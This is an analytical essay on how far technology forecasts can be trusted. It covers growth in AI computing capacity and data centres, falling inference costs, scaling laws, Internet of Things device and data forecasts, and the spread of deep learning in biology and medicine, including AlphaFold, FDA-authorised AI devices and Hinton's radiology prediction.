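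A forecaster also has to specify what is growing. Epoch AI estimated that total capacity tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The starting year matters too, since an earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After four years, capacity would be about 120 times as large if it grew 3.3-fold a year, but about 40 times as large if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

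The definition of "AI computing capacity" has also begun to shift. Raw calculating speed was long the usual measure, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both measures are reasonable, but projecting them four years ahead gives answers that differ by about a factor of ten.

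### Data centres: counting buildings

For data centres, a list of projects can be a better basis for forecasts than a trend. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, from computing power equivalent to 80,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, to 760,000. The trend is based on only ten data points from five sites, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for measurement errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

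Epoch AI also tracks sites under construction, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. It found none that would be much larger than Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, until the second half of 2027. By then, the fitted trend would have reached about 3.6 million, so extending it alone would have overestimated the largest site by a factor of about three. Even the bottom of the trend's 90% range, about 2.6 million, would have been far too high.

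The first part of this forecast has come true. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July, and by November was calling it the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects a return to the trend in early 2028, when a Meta site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million. The fitted trend gives 5.3 million for that date, so "a return to the trend" is a generous description of a figure at the bottom of the range.

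For each record-holding site, Epoch AI thinks there's an 80% chance that its capacity estimate is within a factor of 1.3 and its date within three months. Its estimates for future sites are less certain, and it says delays are more likely than early openings. Its list is unlikely to be complete after 2028, because companies haven't yet announced or financed many later projects. Financing may also get harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

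### Costs fall quickly, but at very different speeds

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The evidence that costs are falling is as strong as for anything in AI, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on another.

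A job that costs $100 today would, after two years, cost 17 cents at the faster of those two rates, 59 cents at Epoch AI's average and nearly $10 at the slower. The average is therefore a risky guide for a business planning to use AI for one particular task. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score stays clearly defined while the benchmark lasts, but that score matters less to customers as it gets cheaper. They move on to harder work and may end up spending more in total.

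### What scaling laws can and can't predict

Scaling laws link these inputs to what comes out. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to the compute and data that went into training it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In a simple version with an illustrative exponent:

error = constant × compute^(−0.05)

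If error is proportional to compute^(−0.05), doubling the compute cuts the error by about 3.4%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 29%. Fuller versions of this formula add a minimum error that no amount of compute can remove.

Sarma and colleagues trace the main scaling-law formulas to papers from 2020 and 2022, and note that the pattern has been surprisingly consistent while compute has grown by several powers of ten. A scaling law predicts roughly how low a model's error should be if someone trains it with a given amount of compute and suitable data. To predict the year a model will reach that error, a forecaster also has to use the trend in compute, which is less certain.

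We also can't predict from a lower error which new abilities a model will have. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, argues that scores usually improve predictably once a model has begun to make progress on a benchmark. Before that point, there's no trend to extend. Epoch AI's example of such a task was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". Within about a year, AI had done it. Epoch AI was right that scaling couldn't predict when this would happen, and anyone who took the lack of progress to mean that it wouldn't happen before 2030 was badly wrong.

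### Why 2030 is a common stopping point

*AI in 2030* extends the trends in all the main inputs to the end of the decade. If they continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025. The hardware to train one would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of America's annual output. Electricity demand from the largest AI systems would grow 2.1-fold a year, and demand from AI in general 1.6-fold. The report puts AI data centres at 1.2% of the world's electricity demand in one place, but says in another that they could easily pass 2%.

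Epoch AI found no compelling reason for the trends to stop before 2030, but it named several things that could break them, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research. Its projections hold only if none of these has a large effect.

After a year, some of the rates look too low. Epoch AI expected installed computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, but its later estimates are 2.6-fold and threefold. It described the revenue of leading AI companies as tripling every year, but the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. These errors are small for one year, and the general picture has held up well, but they could make a large difference by 2030.

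Official bodies are just as cautious about how far ahead they look. The British government's scenarios from GO-Science also stopped at 2030. The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts writes for governments, was meant to appear once a year. According to Sarma and colleagues, the first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that year because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule. The second edition followed in February 2026. An official forecast for 2040 would need a strong justification if even a yearly description of the present goes out of date.

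### Forecasts that can survive a wrong date

Some predictions remain useful even if events come early or late, such as those that set a minimum for what AI will be able to do. *AI in 2030* predicted that by 2030 AI would at least be able to help mathematicians turn rough proofs into formal ones. By September 2026, an AI model had written the whole Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. The prediction was a poor guide to the date, but it was true, and a university that had prepared for it would have prepared for the right thing. Epoch AI also expected research done on computers to advance more by 2030 than research that needs physical experiments. That prediction may last longer, because it could hold whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

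Intervals and conditions can rescue a forecast that would otherwise be too vague or too exact. Here is a weak forecast of a kind that often appears in strategy documents:

> The computing power available for AI will continue to grow dramatically over the coming decades.

Nobody could show that this was wrong, and nobody could plan a power line with it. An improved version might read:

There is an 80% chance that the AI chips sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2029 will have between 5 and 36 times the raw computing power of those sold in the last quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. This forecast assumes that neither war nor a government ban stops Taiwan from exporting advanced chips. It should be revised if annual growth stays below 1.7-fold or above 3.3-fold for two quarters in a row, or if Epoch AI stops publishing the figures.

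The lower and upper limits assume growth of 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold a year for three years. The upper rate matches the average since 2022, and the lower one allows for a marked slowdown from today's 2.5-fold. The 80% is a judgement, but a forecaster who makes many such forecasts can check whether about 80% of them come true. The new version covers only three years, instead of the original's "decades", because the record doesn't support a longer forecast.

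For longer ranges, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use scenarios to plan for advanced AI, as military planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They suggest testing each plan against three views of the future. In one, larger models and AI-assisted research bring human-level AI by the early 2030s. In another, human-level AI has to wait for new methods. In the third, powerful AI may arrive soon but changes the economy slowly. If a plan works in only one of these futures, the people responsible for it should know that it depends on that view being right.

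Each scenario then needs triggers, meaning observable events that would make planners change their minds. One of RAND's triggers is that AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help. If a two-week project counts as 80 hours, METR's current figure of 27 hours would have to double about 1.6 more times. That would take until spring 2027 at the recent pace and autumn 2027 at the older one. But METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes on half of its attempts, and RAND's trigger doesn't specify a success rate, so two officials could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

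Different decisions also call for different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base safety rules on what AI can do in the laboratory, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people use it. Job-training programmes can wait for evidence from the labour market. In 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had.

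### Is a safe forecast any use?

A grid operator might complain that an honest forecast of "between 5 and 36 times" doesn't help them decide whether to build one new power line or four, because the range covers both cases. A single number may be wrong, but the operator can at least order materials based on it.

A wide forecast can still guide the many decisions that don't depend on an exact figure. Suppose an operator is considering four new lines, and the first is worthwhile if local demand from AI doubles. If demand is forecast to grow between three and eight times, the operator can start on that line at once. The forecast doesn't settle whether to build the other three, but it does support buying the land and applying for permits now, then ordering the equipment only if demand passes an agreed level. A single confident figure would not have shown the benefit of waiting to order.

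Waiting for a trigger works only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government starts drafting a safety law once AI can do 80-hour tasks, and needs 18 months to pass it. If the length of the tasks AI can do still doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times by the time the law passes, to about 2,560 hours, which is more than a working year. The government would have to set its trigger far below the level that worries it, and accept that it will sometimes act on a false alarm.

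## How predictable is the growth of data from connected devices?

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who studied AI for decades, wrote for Project Syndicate in 2017 that artificial general intelligence was "certainly not in our foreseeable future". But she had no doubt that the Internet of Things (IoT), the physical devices other than phones and computers that sense, connect and send data, would keep growing as sensors spread through homes, clothes and public places. She thought "a trillion little brothers" might end up watching everyone. GESDA had doubts about forecasting AI, but in 2023 it expected the whole built environment to sense and respond to people within 25 years.

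This confidence is reasonable. Connected devices are cheap, and a meter or factory sensor usually stays in place for years, sending data without anyone deciding each day to use it. *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices*, a 2011 white paper from the Swedish network company Ericsson, estimated that the price of a mobile connection module was falling by 15% a year, which would halve it in a little over four years. Growth is therefore likely, but forecasters still have to estimate how much, and the best-known forecast in the field was wrong by more than a factor of two.

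### Fifty billion devices by 2020

In February 2010, Ericsson's chief executive, Hans Vestberg, told a press conference that the world would have 50 billion connected devices in 2020 (Converge Digest, *Ericsson's Vestberg*, 2010). 3G4G's *50 Billion Connected Devices by 2020 (2025?)* (2010) reported that some people at a conference that May expected this in 2025 or 2030 instead. A year later, *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011), from the network company Cisco, forecast 25 billion devices by 2015 and the same 50 billion by 2020. IBM predicted a trillion by 2015.

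IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020), from a German market research firm, put the actual number at 21.7 billion. That includes about 10 billion phones and computers, which Ericsson and Cisco had also counted. The error as a ratio is:

50 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 2.3

We can measure the error as a delay by estimating when the world will reach 50 billion connected devices. The number of phones and computers has almost stopped growing. If it stays at 10 billion, the total will reach 50 billion when there are 40 billion IoT devices. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives the firm's newer forecast of 39 billion in 2030. On that basis, Vestberg's forecast would come true around 2031, about eleven years late, and the growth he expected in ten years would have taken about 21.

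According to an insider's account from Ericsson (2021), the figure of 50 billion connected devices "was a vision, not a forecast". This is partly fair, since Vestberg called it "our vision" in an interview with Fortune (2010). But in 2011 Ericsson still said the number was within reach and might be exceeded, as Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011) reported. In June 2015 Patrik Cerwall's team at Ericsson corrected it to 26 billion by 2020 in the company's first proper forecast of all connected devices, which executives argued about until the day before its release. The new forecast was still about 20% too high.

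The 2011 white paper contained a warning sign. It supported the number by listing things that could be connected in 2020, including 3 billion utility meters, 1.5 billion vehicles, and 3 billion well-off people, who in rich countries would have five to ten devices each. Even if all 3 billion people had ten devices, the total would be:

30 + 3 + 1.5 = 34.5 billion

The paper also mentioned 100 billion processors able to communicate, but many devices that can connect never do. An analyst quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) thought perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets for cars ever went online.

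Cisco seems to have made a different mistake. Most of its error probably came from the starting figure rather than the growth rate. Evans started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010 and assumed the number would double every five years, but Cisco (2013) estimated that only about 10 billion things were connected. Growth at the same pace from 10 billion in 2013 gives 10 × 2^(7/5) ≈ 26 billion in 2020, which is about a fifth too high, whereas Evans's forecast was more than double the actual number. Cisco may have counted differently in the two papers.

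### What counts as a device

Nobody can count connected devices directly. IEEE Spectrum explains that analysts usually add up each year's sales and subtract the devices they think people have replaced or thrown away. Some also use surveys to estimate how many of the remaining devices are switched on. The total depends heavily on how long analysts assume devices last. For example, if companies sell 5 billion devices a year, there are 20 billion in use if each lasts four years and 30 billion if each lasts six.

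Definitions of a connected device also differ. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2018* (2018) counted 7 billion active IoT devices, leaving out phones, tablets and laptops but including Bluetooth headsets. *The Internet of Things by 2025* (2018), from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, gave a figure of 9.1 billion for the same year. IHS Markit's *Number of Connected IoT Devices to Top 31 Billion in 2018* (2018) gave a figure more than four times IoT Analytics' count, apparently because the firm included phones and computers.

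The estimates for 2025 are much closer together. IoT Analytics gives 21.1 billion devices, Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026) 21 billion, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* 22.3 billion. But Transforma counts 2.4 billion devices on mobile networks and Ericsson about 4.5 billion, even though mobile operators keep records of their connections. The close agreement on the total may therefore be partly luck.

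### Forecasts for 2025

Several firms published forecasts for 2025 that we can now compare with the actual count. The oldest in the table is Machina Research's, reported in Electronics Media's *Global Internet of Things Market to Grow to 27 Billion Devices*. The newest is from IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2021* (2021). Two of the others are from GSMA (2020) and IDC's *Growth in Connected IoT Devices Expected to Generate 79.4ZB of Data* (2019).

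| Forecaster | Forecast range | IoT devices in 2025 | Compared with 21.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Research | 10 years | 27 billion | 28% too high |
| IoT Analytics, 2018 | 7 years | 21.5 billion | 2% too high |
| GSMA, 2018 | 7 years | 25.2 billion | 19% too high |
| IDC, 2019 | 6 years | 41.6 billion | 97% too high |
| GSMA, 2020 | 5 years | 24.0 billion | 14% too high |
| IoT Analytics, 2020 | 5 years | 30.9 billion | 46% too high |
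| IoT Analytics, 2021 | 4 years | 27.1 billion | 28% too high |

Apart from IDC's, these forecasts are good by the standards of AI forecasting. Machina's error after ten years amounts to being about two years early. Some of the errors also come from differences in what counts as a device. GSMA counted more devices than IoT Analytics in 2018, so its forecast would probably have been closer to its own count for 2025.

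All seven forecasts were too high, though, and those from IoT Analytics at first got worse as 2025 approached. Its 2018 forecast was almost exactly right. Two years later the firm raised its forecast by more than 9 billion, citing a boom in China and the popularity of smart speakers and fitness trackers, and then had to lower it again. When the firm reviewed its record in 2025, it compared the result with its 2018 and 2024 forecasts, which were both within 2%, and left out the two bad ones in between.

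A forecast can also get the total right but its parts wrong. GSMA expected mobile networks designed for low-power devices, such as meters, to have 1.8 billion connections in 2025. It later counted one billion, according to *Why the Internet of Things still matters for businesses* (Nordqvist, 2026).

### One camera can outweigh 900,000 meters

The number of devices is a poor guide to the amount of data. Suppose a smart meter sends a 500-byte reading every 15 minutes, and a security camera sends video continuously at 4 megabits a second. In one day they send:

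- Meter: 96 × 500 bytes = 48 kilobytes
- Camera: 0.5 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = 43.2 gigabytes

A camera can send as much data as 900,000 smart meters. In a town with a million such meters and 100 such cameras, adding another million meters would double the number of devices but increase the data by only about 1%, while adding another 100 cameras would nearly double the data.

Much of the expected growth is in devices that produce very little data. Transforma Insights expects the two largest groups in 2035 to be inventory equipment, mostly electronic price labels on shop shelves, and connected televisions and speakers, which mainly receive data. A forecast could therefore be right about the number of devices in 2035 but wrong by a factor of ten about how much data they produce.

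A forecast also depends on whether it counts the data generated, sent or stored. High-definition video at 30 frames a second is about 1.5 gigabits a second before compression, nearly 400 times what the camera in the example sends. If the camera analyses the picture itself and sends only 15 minutes of interesting footage a day, the data sent falls by 99%. The owner may then delete most of the footage after a month. These three amounts can differ by factors of hundreds, and can grow at different rates.

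### IDC's 79.4 zettabytes

The most quoted forecast of IoT data, made in 2019 by the American market research firm IDC, is that connected devices would generate 79.4 zettabytes (79.4 trillion gigabytes) in 2025. This implies growth of 28.7% a year from 2018, according to Converge Digest's *IDC* (2019).

IDC's forecast works out to about 1.9 terabytes a year for each of its 41.6 billion devices, or 5.2 gigabytes a day. The average would be the same if one device in eight were a camera like the one above and the others sent nothing. IDC said surveillance cameras could generate large amounts of data while many machines sent only small bursts, so the forecast depended heavily on the number of cameras and the quality of their video.

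The forecast's target date has arrived, but outsiders can't properly check it, because IDC sells its later estimates of IoT data in paid studies and there is no obvious independent measurement. IDC forecast almost twice as many devices as other firms counted. If it was right about how much data the average device produces, the true total would be about 40 zettabytes, and at the growth rate IDC expected, it would reach 79.4 zettabytes nearly three years late. But the forecast of data could still have been right if there were fewer price labels and more cameras than IDC assumed.

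Very little of this data can have travelled over mobile networks. They carried 203 exabytes a month in 2025, according to figures in IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). That is about 2.4 zettabytes a year, including all phone traffic, and IDC's forecast was more than 30 times as large. The rest would have had to use fixed lines or stay close to the device that produced it. IDC's broader measure of the world's data adds to the confusion because it covers data "created, captured, replicated, and consumed" (IDC, 2025), so copying a video increases the total even if no camera records anything new.

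Phones offer a better test of whether data usage is harder to forecast than the number of devices. In 2019, Ericsson forecast the number of smartphone subscriptions in 2025 to within 1%, but its forecast of data per phone was about 9% too high. Its earlier forecasts of usage were too low by a larger margin. 6GWorld's *Ericsson Report Sheds Light on Mobility Progress Over the Decade* gives the figures for the first two rows below.

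| Year forecast was made | Year forecast | Forecast data per phone each month | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2016 | 0.8 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 2015 | 2021 | 8.5 GB | 11.4 GB |
| 2019 | 2025 | 24 GB | 22 GB |

Ericsson blamed the last error partly on augmented-reality devices that didn't sell as expected. Mobile traffic growth also slowed from almost 70% a year in 2019 to just over 20% in 2026, so a forecast that extended the 2019 trend would have been far too high. Usage may be steadier for simple IoT devices than for phones, because a meter sends the same kind of reading for years, while people choose what to do with a phone every day. It probably isn't steadier for cameras, whose owners can change the picture quality with a software update.

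### What could break the trend

Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce in 2026, which could slow sales of connected devices. The nearest precedent is the chip shortage of 2021. Because of that shortage and the pandemic, IoT Analytics cut its forecast for the number of connected devices in 2025 by 12%, but it still expected the number to grow by 9% during 2021.

Growth in the number of connected devices in use is hard to stop because so many are already installed. The total rose by about 2.6 billion in 2025. Transforma Insights put sales at 5 billion, so roughly 2.4 billion devices must have gone out of use. If sales fell by a fifth and the same number were retired, the total would still grow by 1.6 billion, or about 8%. Sales would have to fall by more than half before the total shrank. Growth in data could slow more than growth in devices, because a camera that analyses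 video needs much more memory than a meter, which needs hardly any.

Dependence on China is a more lasting risk. Three Chinese operators had about 2.9 billion of the world's 4.2 billion mobile IoT connections at the end of 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). A change in Chinese policy could therefore affect the world total. IoT Analytics has already blamed weak Chinese demand for part of its small forecast error in 2025.

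Security and privacy rules could either slow or speed up the growth of data from connected devices. IoT Analytics lists 41 important regulations affecting these devices between 2025 and 2030, and the cost of complying would be hardest to absorb for the cheapest products. But governments also create demand. The European Union, for example, wanted 80% of its utility meters to be smart by 2020.

Processing data on the device is more likely to reduce the amount of data sent than to reduce the number of devices. GESDA expected it to become standard for health monitoring and smart homes, where people want to keep their data private, and thought that devices would increasingly train AI models as well as run them. IoT Analytics (2026) also describes AI moving into the devices. If they are right, GESDA's confident forecast about intelligent devices is a reason to expect each device to send less data.

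### Has sensor data driven AI research?

The main advances in AI since 2012 relied on labelled photographs, text and problems with answers that a computer could check, and very little on data from meters and factory sensors. They don't support the common assumption that more sensor data means faster progress in AI. IDC describes data from connected devices as "now fueling AI", but it also sells studies of that data.

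Most sensor data isn't much use for training a general model. A healthy pump produces nearly the same readings every day, and the rare failures a model could learn from often aren't labeled with their cause. The data also belongs to thousands of companies, which have good reasons not to share it.

Driverless cars and robots are the main exceptions, since they have to learn from cameras and other sensors. Even for these, researchers may not need more devices. GESDA expected breakthroughs in simulation to make training cars and robots much faster and cheaper, which would let developers replace some real sensor data with artificial data.

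In the next few years, AI may influence the growth of device data rather than the reverse. IoT Analytics expects advances in AI to increase demand for device data and so help sell more devices. This is plausible because a company has more reason to install a sensor if software can make sense of the readings. But the IoT forecast would then depend on AI progress, which forecasters were trying to avoid predicting.

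### What is defensible about 2036

The newest forecasts start from almost the same number of devices in 2025 and then separate.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | 39 billion in 2030, over 50 billion by 2035 | 13% until 2030, then slower |
| Ericsson | 47.1 billion in 2031 | 13% |
| Transforma Insights | 48 billion in 2035 | 9% |

Ericsson expects nearly the same number of connected devices in 2031 as Transforma expects in 2035. Extending Transforma's forecast by a year gives about 52 billion devices in 2036. Leaving out IDC's, the worst forecast in the earlier table was 46% too high. If the 52 billion is too high by the same percentage, the actual number will be about 36 billion. If Ericsson is right about 2031 and growth then slows to 5% a year, there will be about 60 billion in 2036. IoT Analytics' figures go back to 2015, so a forecast to 2036 covers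 about as many years as the record.

A defensible forecast is therefore an 80% chance that between 35 and 60 billion IoT devices, by IoT Analytics' definition, will be active at the end of 2036. The 80% is a judgement. The range is wide, but even its lower end is well above today's number.

Connected devices will very probably generate more data in 2036 than they do now, but the amount can't be forecast reliably because it depends on how many of them are cameras, how much data is processed on the device, and what the forecaster counts as data. A network planner who needs a number should forecast cameras separately from meters and labels, and should forecast the data the devices send, which the network operator can measure.

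## How predictable is the spread of deep learning in biology and medicine?

In 2023, GESDA expected AI to bring breakthroughs in precision medicine within ten years, and it was about as confident about medicine as it was about sensors. Forecasts of this kind often combine three separate claims: that laboratories and clinics will use deep learning more, that it will do particular tasks well, and that it will change people's health or jobs by a given date.

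An older kind of software shows why these claims need separate evidence. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a program that marks suspicious spots on breast scans. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002, and soon most American clinics were using it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 scans that radiologists read with such software and 130,000 read without it. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Someone who correctly forecast in 2002 that clinics would buy the software would still have been wrong to expect it to find more cancers.

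### Why proteins suited deep learning

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but working out its shape by experiment has often taken a year or more. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2022) reports almost 220 million known sequences but only about 180,000 solved structures.

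Those solved structures gave a neural network plenty of examples with known answers. The sequences of proteins with unsolved structures also helped. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the positions of the atoms from clues like this.

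Biologists could also test it fairly. In a contest held every two years, teams predict protein structures that other scientists have solved but not yet released. *Where to From Here?* reports that in 2020 the second version of AlphaFold was at least as accurate as experiments for about 70% of the proteins. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reports that John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said DeepMind chose the problem because it could show success or failure "in a clean way". By August 2026 the company had dissolved the team because its original task was largely done.

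AlphaFold also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of a protein. A score above 90 usually means the prediction is accurate enough to study where another molecule might attach. A score below 50 may mean that part of the protein has no fixed shape. Many proteins change shape as they work. Drug designers need to know how they change and how molecules will bind to them, but Randolph notes that researchers still struggle to predict either.

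Medical scans also suit deep learning, because hospitals have stored millions of them along with radiologists' reports. Most questions in medicine are harder for a model to learn to answer. For example, it takes years to find out whether a treatment has lengthened a patient's life, and the answer depends on many things that nobody recorded.

### Three ways to count use

The AlphaFold database, which DeepMind runs with the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, shows the risk of extrapolating from a short trend. The figures come from Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*; DeepMind's history of the project; and the current website, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

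| Date | Predicted structures |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 360,000 |
| July 2022 | over 200 million |
| September 2023 | 214 million |
| September 2026 | over 260 million |

The collection grew more than 500-fold in its first year and only about 1.3-fold in the next four. At the first year's pace, it would have passed 100 billion structures by July 2023. Growth slowed because the collection already covered most of the sequences that biologists had catalogued.

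The number of users has grown more steadily, but the exact figure seems uncertain. Google DeepMind once put it at over 2 million researchers. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) raised that to over 3 million in more than 190 countries. In the same month, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) gave the website's total as 4,501,953. The larger figure may count a person twice if they use two computers. Both 2025 totals are cumulative, so they couldn't fall even if everyone stopped using the database.

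Future counts of AlphaFold users may also miss people who move to other tools. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a much larger open-source atlas of predicted protein structures, made with a different model, ESMFold2. A forecast for 2036 should therefore cover everyone who uses predicted structures, whoever supplies them.

Publications are a better measure of serious use than website visits. Hassabis and colleagues report that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and that over 200,000 have used elements of it in their methods. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the 200,000 papers don't cite AlphaFold directly.

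For science more widely, the LEAP panel estimated that 3% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine engaged with AI in 2022. Its median expert expected 30% by 2030, which implies that the share grows by about 33% a year. At that rate it would reach 100% in 2034, so growth has to slow before 2036 even if the forecast for 2030 is right.

The longest record is of AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA has authorised for sale. The table combines counts from FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* and the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025).

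| Period | AI-enabled devices authorised |
|---|---|
| First ten years from 1995 | 10 in total |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2023 | 221 |
| 2024 | 253 |
| 2025 | 295 |

Annual authorisations grew by about 57% a year between 2015 and 2023, but by only about 15% a year after that. At the earlier pace, 2025 would have had about 545 authorisations, nearly twice the actual number. The total number of authorised devices has continued to grow in 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts it at 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and IntuitionLabs dates the latest decision on the list to June 29.

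One reason to expect this to continue is that most devices, 96% according to FDA Law Blog, have gone through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This usually doesn't require a large trial, and each device cleared gives later applicants another product to compare theirs with.

If the FDA keeps authorising 295 devices a year, the list will reach about 4,700 by the end of 2036. If the annual number keeps growing by 15% a year, the list will reach about 9,700, and if it halves immediately, about 3,100. All three figures are well above today's total, so continued growth is about as safe as a forecast of technology can be.

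However, the list measures what companies may sell, and hospitals may never use some of the products they buy. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The growth is also concentrated in radiology, which accounted for 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that many specialties with a large share of patients have few devices. As of September 2026, no authorised device used generative AI, so the count leaves out any chatbot that a doctor consults informally.

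### A general model designs proteins

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Until recently, forecasters could reasonably have assumed that specialised models would dominate AI in biology.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, it proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow this. Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese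 news report on the work.

The same report compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. With 322 designs, chance alone could put OpenAI's rate anywhere from about 8% to 14%, which isn't enough to explain the gap. The gap may come from differences between the two experiments, because some proteins are much harder to bind than others.

A second experiment had higher success rates, but the task was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked. OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound.

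In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% of those from RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model's advantage has not yet been confirmed in a laboratory.

These results make it harder to predict which kind of AI biologists will use in 2036, because a general model now performs nearly as well as a specialised one on work it wasn't built for. They do strengthen the prediction that some AI system will design proteins that bind to their targets, since two quite different methods can now do it. They provide little evidence about medicine, because a protein that binds to its target in a dish may be useless or harmful in a patient.

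### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

In October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in October 2026.

Hinton was partly right about performance. In a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in one group, as is usual. In the other group, AI decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. That is far better than the older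 software managed. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI on one kind of scan, whereas Hinton had predicted that AI would outperform radiologists.

Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the radiology profession, counted 30,723 American radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17%. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, grew by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

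Besides reading images, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scan a patient needs. If software makes each reading faster and cheaper, doctors may also order more scans. So a forecaster who knew exactly how accurate the software would be in 2026 could still have got the number of radiologists wrong.

Acting on the forecast would have been costly. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and roughly 1,100 start each year. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, five years' worth of new radiologists would have been missing by 2026:

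5 × 1,100 = 5,500

That is about 15% of the 2023 workforce, at a time when demand was rising.

### Still waiting for the first approved drug

By October 2026 the FDA had yet to fully approve a drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that should get an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as "AI-discovered" is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI has to do.

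Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Few AI drugs have reached human trials. Those that do tend to do better than other drugs in the first phase, but Bilodeau warns that this advantage may not last.

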